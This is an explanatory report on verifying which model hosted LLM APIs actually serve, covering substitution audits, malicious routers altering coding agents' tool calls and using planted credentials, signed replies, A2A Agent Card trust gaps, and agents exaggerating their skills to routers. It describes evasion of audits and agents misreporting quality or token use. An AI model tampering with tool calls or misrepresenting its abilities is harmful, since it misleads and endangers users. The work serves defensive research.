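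**Comparing log-probabilities.** Some APIs return the probability the model gave to each token, usually as a logarithm. An auditor who has the advertised model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run the same text through their own copy and compare the results. This test is much more sensitive and can detect even quantisation, although different chips and software also cause small differences. The seller can prevent it by not returning the probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic returned none, and OpenAI returned only those of the 20 most likely candidates for each token. Both companies also keep the weights of their main models private, so an outside auditor has no copy to compare with.

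An auditor can run a standard benchmark and compare the result with the published score. This requires only the model's text output. However, a seller can recognise well-known questions and send them to the real model. It can also hide the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, so that the setting could explain a poor score. Even if the seller does neither, benchmarks barely distinguish a model from its quantised version. In Cai and colleagues' tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and its quantised version scored 77.8%.

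**Attestation by secure hardware.** Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The processor measures the software and weights loaded there and signs the measurement, which the customer compares with the published value for the advertised model. Cai and colleagues found that running a model this way reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, and delayed the first token by about 16%. Software tricks don't defeat this check, but the seller has to own suitable hardware and agree to take part, and the customer has to trust the chip maker. The secure area must also sign its replies, or the seller could present a valid measurement and answer from a different machine.

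### Why one odd reply is not enough

Suppose a seller answers 5% of requests with a substitute model. The chance that none of 59 requests goes to the substitute is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. A customer who sends 59 requests therefore has a 95% chance of receiving at least one substituted reply, but still has to recognise it.

Suppose the customer has a check that catches every substituted reply but also flags 5% of genuine ones. Among the 59 replies, it flags about 3 substituted and about 3 genuine ones. An honest seller would also produce about 3 flags, so a single flag is almost no evidence of substitution. The auditor has to test whether the total is higher than an honest seller would produce.

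| Replies checked | Expected flags, honest seller | Expected flags, 5% substituted | Accuse the seller at | Honest sellers accused | Substituting sellers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3 | 6 | 7 flags | 3% | 35% |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 16 flags | 4% | 83% |
| 400 | 20 | 39 | 28 flags | 5% | 98% |

Real checks miss some substitutes, so they need more replies than this or a lower rate of false flags. They must also allow for differences among honest sellers, whose replies are flagged at different rates because each seller runs the model with different settings.

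### API-TAIL: allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for model substitution while allowing for differences in how honest providers run the same model. These providers may use different temperatures, discourage the model from repeating words, or add a standard system prompt, and they seldom document it. Such choices tend to shift all the replies together, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. The test removes the common shift and counts the unlikely replies that remain.

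The auditor collects about 200 replies and runs each through their own copy of the advertised model. For each token, the copy gives a surprisal (minus the logarithm of the token's probability), which is high when the token was unlikely. The auditor subtracts the surprisal that the model's own writing would have had on average at that point, adds up these differences over the reply to get S, and divides by the standard deviation to be expected, √V:

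z = S / √V

A reply with an excess surprisal of 12 and an expected standard deviation of 3 has a z-score of 4, which is very unusual for the advertised model.

These quantities all depend on the temperature, which the auditor doesn't know. API-TAIL tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one that brings the sum of the whole batch's z values closest to zero. It then counts the replies whose z is still above 3. To set a limit on this count, Mei and colleagues generated replies from the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations, found the count that each configuration exceeded only 5% of the time, and took the highest. The limits were between 5 and 8 replies out of 200.

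The researchers tested API-TAIL on 26 ordinary endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, which they treated as honest. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9%. They then mixed in real replies from other models. When 10% of the replies came from a substitute, API-TAIL detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In the settings where they compared it with model equality testing, the latter never detected the main substitutes under the same allowance for honest differences. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

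The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to catch. In one setting, with long replies from the developer's own platform, API-TAIL detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the older release wrote a quarter of the replies. Updates often change little about how a model writes, so a reseller that keeps serving the previous release would probably be the least likely to be caught by this test. The researchers work at a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and tested their own method on mixtures they had made, so a trial by outsiders against an unwilling seller would be more convincing.

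API-TAIL's results also depend on which configurations count as honest. Mei and colleagues include quantised versions among the legitimate configurations, while Cai and colleagues treat undisclosed quantisation as substitution. Mei and colleagues' choice keeps the test from flagging many ordinary providers, but a customer who paid for full precision would get no warning of quantisation. Yet API-TAIL flagged one provider in 79% to 99% of audits, even though that provider documents that it adds its own system prompt. A flag is therefore a reason to question the seller before accusing it.

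### Auditing through reasoning summaries

API-TAIL requires the advertised model's weights, so it cannot test the closed models that relays most often sell. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes SUMMARK, which requires the provider's cooperation in advance but no access to its systems afterwards. It uses the short reasoning summaries that some models show next to their answers.

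The auditor gives each model a secret set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries, without changing its answers. The provider switches on the add-on whenever it writes a summary under that model's name. To check a published summary, the auditor counts the secret words, subtracts the number expected from calibration and divides by the standard deviation. If the score is too low, the summary probably didn't come from the model on the label. Because each model has a different add-on, the auditor can also work out which of the registered models wrote the summary.

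Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that this test reliably detects a switch to another model family or size, but that heavy rewriting of the summary weakens the signal. A dishonest provider could evade the test more easily by having the expensive model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the test certifies only the summary unless something else links it to the answer. The test suits a provider that has agreed to an audit, for example to win a government contract, but is of little use against an anonymous relay.

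### Twenty relays selling frontier models

For closed models, an auditor can still compare a relay with the official API. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, where the model reliably gets some facts right and others wrong, in a pattern that differs for a cheaper model. Across 16 endpoints, the method detected all 155 test substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls.

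In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to test 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They chose 25 questions per model that the official model usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong, and asked each question five times. The answers differed from the official ones at 7 of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price, and at 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. At the worst relay, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 got 41% of answers right, compared with 100% through Anthropic.

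A gap this large between the cheap and the expensive relays would occur about 7% of the time even if price made no difference, so the link with price is only suggestive. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no relation between price and lost accuracy in their 24 shadow endpoints. In both audits, some customers who paid the official price or more got something different from the official model, though cheap relays may well be riskier.

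Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, and 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost a flag. Some of these changes were small and may be noise. One relay that charged the official price passed the first time. In the second round, it sometimes claimed that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not been awarded yet, and answered correctly on other attempts. This would fit a relay that sends part of its traffic to an older model. A customer who tests a relay only once, before signing up, would miss such a change.

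Other differences may arise without substitution. One flagged relay wraps requests in instructions meant for a coding tool, which could make the real Claude Opus 5 answer worse. In an early trial, Wu and colleagues removed an instruction about refusals from their own requests, and Claude Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40.

The test is also poor at detecting substitutions between related models. In a simulation, it always detected when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers, but only 4% of the time when the replacement was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. A determined seller could make detection even harder by fine-tuning a weaker model to imitate the fingerprints of a stronger one, as researchers did in work cited by *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*

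Wu and colleagues found two problems that testing a relay's answers would never reveal. One relay billed each request for thousands of input tokens that the official API did not count, and four relays returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them.

### 428 routers and altered tool calls

A tool call is an instruction from the model to the customer's software, for example to install a package or run a command. A coding agent carries out the instruction with the programmer's permissions, so a relay that alters a tool call can do much more damage than one that substitutes a different model.

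*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid routers bought on online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. Two routers attacked only when certain conditions were met, which helps them pass a short test. The researchers also planted Amazon cloud credentials that would alert them to any use, and 17 routers used them. Another router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had let it see.

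About 2% of the routers altered tool calls and 4% used planted credentials. These routers came from informal marketplaces and free lists, and the shares are probably much lower among established companies. Still, a programmer who sends every request through one router for months could lose a password if that router is malicious.

An honest router can also expose its users if it is badly secured or connected to a compromised router. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoys, which carried 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 sessions, the agent was already running in autonomous mode, so nobody would have had to approve an altered command.

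Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 replies from their 20 relays, which is still consistent with the larger study. If 2% of relays inject code, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. Their requests also contained no passwords and ran no tools, so the test would have missed any attack triggered only by one of these.

Customers can partly protect themselves without the router's help. Liu and colleagues tested a gate that blocks any tool call a policy doesn't allow, a filter for unusual replies, and a log that nobody can edit afterwards. The gate limits what a bad router can do, but it can't detect whether a permitted command came from the model or the router.

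### Signed replies

A signature from the model's provider could settle that question. Liu and colleagues report that no provider currently enforces a cryptographic check between the customer and the model. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes one that existing APIs could add without changing the format of their requests and answers:

1. The customer's program asks for a signature and includes a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
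2. The provider computes a hash of the request it received and another of its reply. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.
3. The provider signs both hashes with a private key and attaches the signature to the reply.
4. The customer's program recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the provider's public key.

If a relay changes the question, the answer or a tool call, the hashes no longer match. If it answers with a cheaper model from another company, it can't produce the signature of the company whose model it advertised. The customer can require a signature, so that a reply without one counts as a failure. When a reply arrives in pieces, a chain of hashes reveals any that are missing or out of order.

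Some relays alter requests or replies for good reasons, such as removing personal data. Guan lets the customer choose which parts of the request the signature covers, and lets trusted intermediaries sign a receipt for each change they make. The receipts show the customer who made each change, but not whether it was sensible.

Guan acknowledges that a provider's signature does not prove exactly which weights ran or that there was no hidden prompt, and that a dishonest provider can sign a false claim. If OpenAI signed a reply as GPT-6 Astra, the customer would know that no relay had altered it, but would still have to trust OpenAI about the model. Secure hardware could show which model ran, if the provider used it. Signatures also don't guarantee a correct bill. Wu and colleagues point out that a signed token count can still be wrong, and that a relay can add charges after the provider has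 signed.

Guan has built only a prototype, and the ordinary relay APIs that Wu and colleagues tested offered nothing like it. Model companies have mixed incentives to provide signatures. Signatures would protect their reputations from resellers who sell something worse under their names, but would also make unauthorised resale more trustworthy, including in countries where the companies refuse to sell. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ask for a separate service that only confirms a model's identity, but this would raise the same problem.

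Other proposals secure the relay itself. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) would run it inside attested secure hardware, so that its owner could not tamper with the traffic. *VeriRouter* (2026) would let a router prove that it followed its declared rules in choosing a model and handling the request, without revealing its private data. The proof adds about 4 seconds when the router chooses a model for every turn of a conversation, and 0.11 seconds when it keeps the same model for the session. Users would probably accept the shorter delay. The declared rules could still favour services that pay the router's operator a commission.

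## The Agent2Agent protocol and what an assistant can verify about another agent

A relay's customer can compare the relay's answers with those of the official model, but an assistant that uses another company's agent over A2A has no official version to compare it with. The assistant chooses an agent mainly from its Agent Card, which the other company writes about its own agent. The assistant can check who published the card, but it has few ways to check whether the card is true.

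### One translation task over A2A

Suppose the contract from the earlier example goes to an agent run by Clausewright, an invented translation agency. Under version 1.0 of the protocol, which the project froze in March 2026 according to Ghumare, the exchange has six steps:

1. The assistant downloads the Agent Card from a fixed path on Clausewright's website. It could also get the card from a registry, or the operator could have stored the card's address in advance.
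2. The assistant reads which skills the agent offers, how to log in and where to send requests. A card can list several types of connection, and the assistant uses the first one it supports.
3. The assistant checks the website's security certificate and logs in. It gets its credentials outside the protocol, for example through an account that the operator has with Clausewright.
4. The assistant sends a message with the contract and the instruction to translate it. Clausewright's server creates a task and gives it an identifier.
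5. The assistant follows the task's state, which goes from "submitted" to "working". The task may pause if the agent needs an authorisation or more input, such as whether to use British or American English. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.
6. The assistant collects the translated file, which the protocol calls an artifact.

Clausewright's agent sets the task's state, so "completed" means only that the agent reports having finished. The agent also decides which messages stay in the task's history. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* forbids clients from relying on messages to deliver critical information. So if the agent promises in a message to delete the contract after a day, the assistant should keep its own copy of that promise. The user then depends on the operator to produce that copy in a dispute.

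### An invented Agent Card

The following card is invented and shortened. Clausewright has signed it, and the assistant already has the company's public key from a source it trusts.

| Field | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Clausewright Ltd | Proven by the signature and the known key |
| Address for requests | A server on Clausewright's domain | Proven by the security certificate when the assistant connects |
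| Version | 2.3.0 | Signed but self-declared |
| Capabilities | Sends live updates | Signed but self-declared, until the assistant tries it |
| Skill | "Translates German contracts into English as accurately as a sworn translator" | Signed but self-declared |
| Example request | "Translate this supply agreement" | Signed but self-declared |
| Documentation | Link to a page that promises to delete documents after 24 hours | Unchecked, since the signature covers the link but not the page |

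The standard card has no fields for the agent's price, the model behind it, its subcontractors or how long it keeps documents. An assistant looking for a translation under $5 therefore has to find the price elsewhere. Developers can add such fields through extensions, but other agents may not support those extensions.

An agent's listed skills and example requests matter most for getting work. Ghumare tells developers that a routing agent reads the skills when deciding whether to send a task, and says the examples are closer to product copy than to documentation. A developer who follows this advice will write them as advertising, which may still be accurate.

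An agent may also show a fuller card after login and vary it by client, for good reasons such as offering customers the skills they have paid for. But an auditor with a different account may see different claims from those the assistant relied on.

### What a signature establishes

A signed card works like the signed replies that Guan proposes for model providers. If anyone had changed "German" to "Japanese" along the way, the assistant's check would fail. Before signing or checking, each side puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces, so that differences in layout don't make the check fail.

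The signature shows that the holder of the private key wrote this text, but not which company the key belongs to. A signature can include a link to the public key, but an assistant that only follows the link learns just that the card's author also controls the key. To confirm the company, the assistant needs the company's key from elsewhere, such as a list of known providers. The specification allows clients to keep such a list but doesn't require it, and signing a card is also optional.

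The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* presents signed cards as a tool for "cryptographic identity verification". This is accurate, but the user can't learn from an agent's identity whether it translates well or deletes documents on time. A careless agency can also validly sign its card. The card has no expiry date, so a two-year-old card still passes the check if its key remains valid.

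The signature adds little when the assistant downloads the card directly from Clausewright's website, because the site's security certificate already ties the card to that domain. It adds more when the card arrives through a registry. The signature is also useful after something has gone wrong, because Clausewright can't plausibly deny having claimed the accuracy of a sworn translator. But someone must have kept the signed card, and the operator has little reason to keep it if it would show that the operator chose badly.

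### Why the designers keep agents opaque

A2A keeps agents opaque, so the assistant can't look inside Clausewright's agent to check the claims. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, the project's own description, gives its aim as letting agents built by different companies on different software work together. If companies only have to agree on the messages, each can choose its own tools and replace them without asking its partners.

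Opacity also protects trade secrets. If Clausewright's costs were as low as the server owner's in the earlier example, an operator that saw its instructions, glossaries and choice of model could copy them and buy directly from the model's provider. Companies would probably offer fewer agents if they had to publish how those agents work.

This is a much better reason to hide instructions and glossaries than to hide where the user's contract goes. Clausewright could tell the assistant that it sends documents to a subcontractor in another country without revealing how it translates them. The subcontractor's name can be a trade secret too, but an auditor could check it in confidence. Version 1.0 doesn't require any of this, so a dishonest company can hide its shortcuts under the same rule that protects know-how.

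### Eleven guarantees that version 1.0 lacks

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the text of specification v1.0.0 for security properties it fails to guarantee. The paper assumes that every party follows all requirements and recommendations and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. Any remaining gap is therefore in the specification rather than in careless software, though developers can still close it by adding their own protections.

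The researchers used Claude models to break the specification into 929 statements and turn these into a map of the protocol with 37 states and 76 transitions. They then searched the map for sequences of permitted steps that violate one of the protocol's security goals. Five runs produced 17 candidates. An automated check rejected one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, dismissed four because existing rules prevent them, and found one duplicate.

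| Stage | The specification does not guarantee that |
|---|---|
| Discovery | an agent has the skills listed on its card |
| Discovery | the key that signed a card belongs to the provider named on it |
| Starting a task | only authorised clients can join an existing conversation |
| Carrying out a task | live updates stop when a client loses access |
| Carrying out a task | a result sent in pieces arrives intact |
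| Carrying out a task | a task stays unchanged between a check and the action that relies on it |
| Carrying out a task | the address for notifications belongs to the client that gave it |
| Pausing a task | a request for authorisation stays within what the task needs |
| Pausing a task | agents further down a chain know on whose behalf they are working |
| Pausing a task | a chain of agents doesn't loop back on itself |
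| Pausing a task | a paused task ever ends |

These results depend heavily on human judgement. More than a quarter of the distinct candidates that passed the automated check were wrong, and the reviewers were judging the output of their own method. Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines the share of findings that are correct with the share of real gaps found. With 11 of 15 findings correct, the score can be that high only if the method missed nothing. The researchers therefore seem to have counted only gaps among their own candidates, so version 1.0 may lack other guarantees too. The map still clearly helped, since Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine gaps in two runs when given the specification alone, and all nine failed the automated check.

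A2A does not guarantee that conversations stay confidential. It lets an agent group related tasks into a context, so that a second contract can build on what the agent learned from the first. The specification requires the agent to check who may access a task but has no matching rule for contexts, so keeping one client's terms hidden from another depends on Clausewright adding its own check. The researchers propose tying each context to the client that created it and rejecting anyone the owner hasn't authorised.

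The guarantee about chains matters when a user has to approve something, because each agent can identify only the agent that contacted it directly. If a subcontractor of Clausewright needs an authorisation, its request goes back through Clausewright and the assistant, and reaches the user without any proof of who made it.

Lotfi and colleagues reported these two findings to the project's maintainers and proposed fixes. They say A2A's Technical Steering Committee has responded and is working with them on changes to the specification. The committee includes representatives of AWS, Cisco and Google, according to Microsoft (2026). The researchers do not list the lack of any check on skills among the findings they reported.

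It is debatable whether unchecked skills are a flaw in the protocol. Web standards don't guarantee that a shop delivers what it advertises, and aren't expected to. But a person choosing a shop can read reviews or ask a friend, while an assistant that picks an agent automatically may have only the agents' cards. Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign a statement linking a skill to a particular agent and key for a limited period. In their formal model, this statement closed the gap that A2A's existing protections left open. The model assumes that someone competent tests the skill. The researchers also acknowledge that the statement wouldn't cover how the agent behaves on a given job.

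### The provenance paradox

In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) studied what happens when some agents describe their skills dishonestly. Relying on these descriptions can make a router's choices worse than having no information about the agents, because the agents that exaggerate most win the work.

Prakash simulated ten agents with true quality scores between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and three exaggerated it by 0.35 to 0.45. A router then assigned 100 tasks under each of three rules. The quality of each result was the chosen agent's true score plus a little random noise.

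| Rule for choosing an agent | Average quality | Share of tasks won by exaggerating agents |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest self-claimed score | 0.55 | 100% |
| Highest true score ("attested") | 0.95 | 0% |

A router that chooses agents by their claimed scores would pick an agent with a true score of 0.55 that claims 0.98 over one that accurately reports 0.95. Choosing this way does worse than random choice whenever the agent with the highest claim has a true score below the pool's average. If that agent's true score were 0.75, the router would still miss the best agent but would do better than random choice.

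The paradox therefore depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Prakash varied both, along with the number of agents. Choosing an agent by its self-claims did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 combinations, mostly those in which at least 30% of agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount. In the other combinations, the claims still carried some useful information. Nobody knows which combination resembles the agents available today. However, exaggeration carries no penalty if no one checks, so even if agents' claims were honest now, that would probably not last long.

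The simulated router also doesn't learn from earlier tasks, so it sends the 100th task to the same disappointing agent as the first. A real operator would notice if customers complained, but complaints are a weak signal of translation quality when customers can't read the translations.

Prakash also ran a small trial with real models. The three agents were Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences. The restricted copy was listed with the highest claimed quality. The agents were tested on ten reasoning tasks, and another instance of Sonnet graded the answers out of 10. Routing by claimed quality always chose the restricted Haiku and scored 8.90, while random choice scored 9.30.

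Ten tasks are too few to show that a difference of 0.4 points is real. Always choosing Sonnet, which Prakash treated as the attested best, scored 9.30, the same as choosing at random. If the random rule used all three agents equally often and each performed as it did elsewhere in the trial, the ordinary Haiku would have had to average 9.7 and beat Sonnet. Either Sonnet wasn't the best at these tasks, or chance explains much of the result. The trial is consistent with the paradox but adds little evidence beyond the simulation.

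### Attested quality

Prakash's first remedy is to label each quality score with its source, which may be the agent's own claim, the system's measurements on past tasks, a trusted organisation's endorsement, or an outside benchmark. A router could then ignore scores that agents gave themselves.

The simulation doesn't test this remedy. Its "attested" router receives the true scores without error, so its result of 0.95 is the quality of the best agent in the pool. Prakash reports an effect size of 9.51 standard deviations for this router compared with random choice, but the averages and spreads that Prakash lists give about 2.2. The larger figure better fits the comparison with self-claimed scores. Both figures measure the benefit of perfect information, and Prakash acknowledges that no infrastructure for attesting scores exists yet.

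Attesting to an agent's quality requires testing, which costs money. Suppose one agent translates 95% of contracts acceptably and another 85%. A tester would need about 50 contracts per agent to rank the two correctly 95% of the time. At $3.50 per translation, that is $175 for each agent, plus the much larger cost of paying a bilingual reviewer to judge the results. Nobody would spend this on a single $4.50 job, but an organisation that tests agents for thousands of users could.

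The score also describes the agent only on the day of the test. Clausewright could switch to a cheaper model afterwards, as some relays seem to do, and the version number on its card would change only if Clausewright changed it. Testers would have to repeat the tests without warning, from accounts that look like ordinary customers'. Prakash's claim that a router is immune to the paradox if it relies only on attested scores therefore holds only if testers are accurate and honest. If agents pay for their own tests, lenient testers will attract more business.

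### Delegation contracts

The second remedy is an explicit contract attached to each task. It states the objective, the criteria for success, a budget, a deadline, how many times the agent may pass the work on, and what happens after a breach. In Prakash's example, an agent has a budget of 6,000 tokens for a summary and uses 8,200. The client's software then rejects the result under a strict policy, or accepts it and records the breach under a lenient one.

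| Term in a contract with Clausewright | Can the assistant check it? |
|---|---|
| The price is at most $3.50 | Yes, if the price appears on a bill |
| The translation arrives within an hour | Yes |
| The agent uses at most 6,000 tokens | No, it relies on Clausewright's own count |
| The agent does not hire a subcontractor | No |
| The translation is accurate | No, unless someone reviews it |

Such a contract would help a user who asked for a translation under $5, since it lets software apply the limit before paying. It would help much less with a bad translation. Prakash acknowledges that agents can misreport their token use, that the criteria for success are free text that software can't verify, and that nothing enforces the limit on passing work to other agents. An agent that doesn't recognise the contract carries out the task as usual.

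Prakash found that a contract adds 525 bytes to each request and that checking its deadline and budget takes less than a microsecond. The experiments don't compare tasks with and without a contract, so it remains unknown whether contracts lead to better work. Contracts may still be useful, because a written budget and deadline make it easier to show later that an agent broke its terms.

### Who vouches for agents in a registry

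A registry is a catalogue in which assistants can look up agents. It could spread the cost of testing over many users and remove agents that fail. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* mentions registries for a single company or team as well as public marketplaces. A later copy, *Agent Discovery in A2A*, notes that the protocol still doesn't prescribe a standard interface for registries, so each registry's operator can decide what a listing means.

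A company's own catalogue is the simplest case. The company decides which agents to admit, how strictly to check them and when to remove them. Bad choices also harm the company, so its interests are mostly the same as those of the employees who use the catalogue. A public registry earns money or influence from listing other companies' agents, but the harm from admitting bad ones falls on its users.

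Hashgraph Online runs a live public registry of agents from A2A and several other networks. Users can filter the agents by price and trust score. In its promotional material, the operator claims to validate agents' identities and "signals" on a blockchain every day. Validating an identity has the same limits as checking a signature. How much the trust score adds depends on what the signals measure. The operator also advertises end-to-end encryption that leaves it "universally blind" to users' data. This protects confidentiality but prevents the operator from judging agents by their answers to users. It would have to send its own test requests or rely on users' ratings.

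According to Hashgraph Online's *Registry Broker Alpha*, the same service searches for agents and passes messages to them. If its operator earns more when it carries more messages, the operator has a reason to admit agents generously and avoid removing popular ones. The conflict of interest can be stronger if the operator also has a stake in what it lists. Hashgraph Online names OpenAI's searchable store of custom GPTs and Coinbase's catalogue of AI services as similar projects. OpenAI's store lists assistants that run on OpenAI's own models, so someone who searches only there won't find a competitor's.

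OpenAgenet, still a prototype, would avoid depending on one operator. The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes federated governance, partly on a blockchain, along with a verified identity for each agent or tool and trusted search. Sharing decisions among several organisations would make it harder for any one of them to favour its own agents, provided they are independent of one another. A public record of decisions could let outsiders see whom the members admitted or removed.

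A related technical draft, *Trust-Governed Resource Identity and Discovery Architecture for OpenAgenet* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), argues that finding an agent isn't enough, because whoever relies on it also needs grounds for trusting it. Xu, Li and their two colleagues all work at CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. If institutes like CAICT decided which agents to admit, commissions would probably influence them less than they would a commercial marketplace, but political pressure to exclude certain agents might influence them more. The draft is informational and has no standing as an internet standard.

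Registries can easily end up certifying only that a listing is genuine. The open-source project AGNTCY (2026) offers a federated directory that confirms each record's origin and authenticity. Its draft at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, identifies every record by a hash of its content, so users can be sure they are reading the listing as its author wrote it. If Clausewright exaggerated its accuracy, its listing would still pass these checks.

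Removing an agent from a registry also doesn't take it offline. Clausewright could keep its card on its own website, where any assistant can find it, and stay listed in other registries. The specification encourages clients to store cards for a while to save traffic, so an assistant might go on hiring Clausewright for hours or days after a registry removed it. For removal to protect users, assistants would have to check an agent's status shortly before each task and refuse agents that no registry they trust currently lists. Refusing unlisted agents would also shut out honest newcomers and give the registries more power over which agents get work.

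## Paid placement in the results that AI agents read

Registries and other tool servers determine which options an AI agent sees. Some of them offer paid placement, in which a seller pays for its offer to appear in the results or pays a commission on the sales that follow. Most of the evidence so far concerns goods and travel, but a server that compares translation agencies could earn money in the same ways.

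### Shopify's commissions

Shopify, whose software runs online shops, offers a product search that AI agents can call through MCP. Shopify's *Earn with promoted placements* explains how an agent's operator can earn commission from this search. After joining the program, the operator turns on commission for a saved search configuration. When the agent searches with that configuration, Shopify can blend promoted products into the ranked results. If the user follows a link and buys within seven days, Shopify pays the operator 0.3% of the order, including eligible items the agent never recommended.

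Stores can add to this through Shop Campaigns, Shopify's paid promotion program. The extra commission applies only to US campaigns, and only if the buyer completes the purchase in Shop, Shopify's own app and website. Shopify's sample search result shows a total commission rate of 1.5%.

| How the user buys a $100 product | Operator's commission |
|---|---|
| On the store's own website, at the base rate | $0.30 |
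| In Shop, at the sample's total rate of 1.5% | $1.50 |
| The same 1.5% product, but the agent places the order through Shopify's checkout interface | $0.30 |
| From a store that doesn't sell through Shopify | Nothing |

The operator therefore earns five times as much by sending the user to Shop as by letting the agent complete the order, even if the user wanted the agent to do it. For these products, the search results link to Shop instead of the store's website.

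A flat percentage commission slightly favours expensive products, since 0.3% of $120 is 6 cents more than 0.3% of $100. Rates that differ between products can distort the choice much more. At 1.5%, an $80 pair of shoes earns the operator $1.20, four times as much as a $100 pair at 0.3%.

These sums are small compared with a subscription. A company that charges $20 a month for an assistant would have to sell each subscriber about $6,700 of goods a month at a 0.3% commission, or $1,300 at 1.5%, to earn the same amount. It probably wouldn't risk losing many subscribers for these commissions, but a company with a free assistant has less to lose.

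Shopify also takes the commission back if the buyer returns the product, which gives operators a reason to avoid bad recommendations. This works for shoes that don't fit, but it would work much less well for a contract translation that the user can't judge.

### What Shopify leaves open

Shopify has already changed the terms during the preview. In an earlier version of the same page, the 1.5% in the sample was added to the base rate, so a $100 order would have earned $1.80. Commission from stores was still only planned. Shopify also told developers that they needn't compare products' rates when deciding what to promote, because all were the same. The current version drops both the flat rate and that advice. Search configurations that an operator saves after joining now earn commission by default, whereas previously the operator had to turn it on for each one.

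Search Engine Journal (2026) found nothing in the documentation, as of 27 October, about whether a higher commission moves a product up the list. Shopify has not named any developers that have joined the program and admits them by invitation from a waitlist, so the program may have affected few purchases so far.

It is also unclear how models respond to the commission rate, which appears in the same search result as the product's price and rating. In a test described in the article, two Claude models picked a water bottle 84 times out of 100 when it was listed with 447,221 reviews, although the store's own page showed 6,537. The article doesn't report how often they picked it with the correct count, and its author hasn't tested commission rates. An operator could also instruct its model to ignore the rate or to prefer products with high rates.

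An operator in the program could investigate the ranking by running the same search with and without commission and comparing the order of the products. Outsiders can't, because Shopify returns only unpaid results to them. The usage rules in Shopify's *About Catalogs* also forbid systematic or automated data collection, so an operator that ran a thousand such comparisons would probably break the rules.

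Shopify leaves the labelling to the operator as well. It asks operators to label promoted products and to tell users about the commission before they act on a result, but it doesn't prescribe the wording. Each promoted product in a search result has a field with the commission rate, which the operator's software can use to add a label. But if the agent looks up a product it already knows instead of searching, the response lacks this field, even though the operator can still earn commission on the purchase. An operator that labels only the marked products would leave some paid recommendations unlabelled.

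### A census of ads in tool results

Under Shopify's program, the money goes to the agent's operator. A tool server's owner can also earn money by putting ads in the server's results. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is among public MCP servers. They counted an item as an ad only if they found evidence of a paid relationship, such as a sponsored label or an affiliate link, which contains a code that earns someone a commission if the user buys.

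The researchers collected server addresses from ad networks' documentation, software registries, public logs of website security certificates, 41 directories of MCP servers, and developers' public settings files on GitHub. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 addresses, of which 101,363 listed their tools without requiring a login.

They then called the tools with queries a language model had written for each one. To avoid changing data or charging advertisers for clicks, they called only tools that appeared to be read-only and skipped any that handled private data. They got usable results from 214,186 tools on 79,892 servers. Keyword lists flagged possible ads in the results and in the servers' own descriptions, and language models checked a sample against written definitions. A server counted only if two of these checks agreed.

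The census found evidence of ads on 579 servers, or 0.57% of the open endpoints. The evidence was in the descriptions of 495 servers and in the responses of 226 servers to test queries, with 142 servers in both groups. Someone who read the descriptions before connecting would have had no warning about the other 84 servers that returned ads. Pouryousef and colleagues estimate that about 496 servers return ads once they allow for those outside their sample, though this figure relies on the judgement of a single model. Ads were even rarer in MCP servers that users install on their own computers, appearing in 52 of 122,656 software packages.

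These figures are a lower bound. Another 159,724 endpoints, more than the number that were open, required credentials, and only their users can see any ads there. The census also couldn't have counted Shopify's promoted products, since Shopify doesn't show them to anonymous callers. The two largest directories blocked the researchers' crawler, and a server that shows ads only for certain queries or in certain countries could have been counted as ad-free.

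The share of servers that carry ads also doesn't measure the share of requests that involve them. If one of the 579 servers is very popular, its ads may reach more users than the rest combined, but if all of them are obscure, hardly anyone sees these ads. The researchers name travel and shopping sites such as Expedia and Amazon as the ads' destinations, so it is uncertain whether ads for AI services are equally rare.

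### Who inserts the ads

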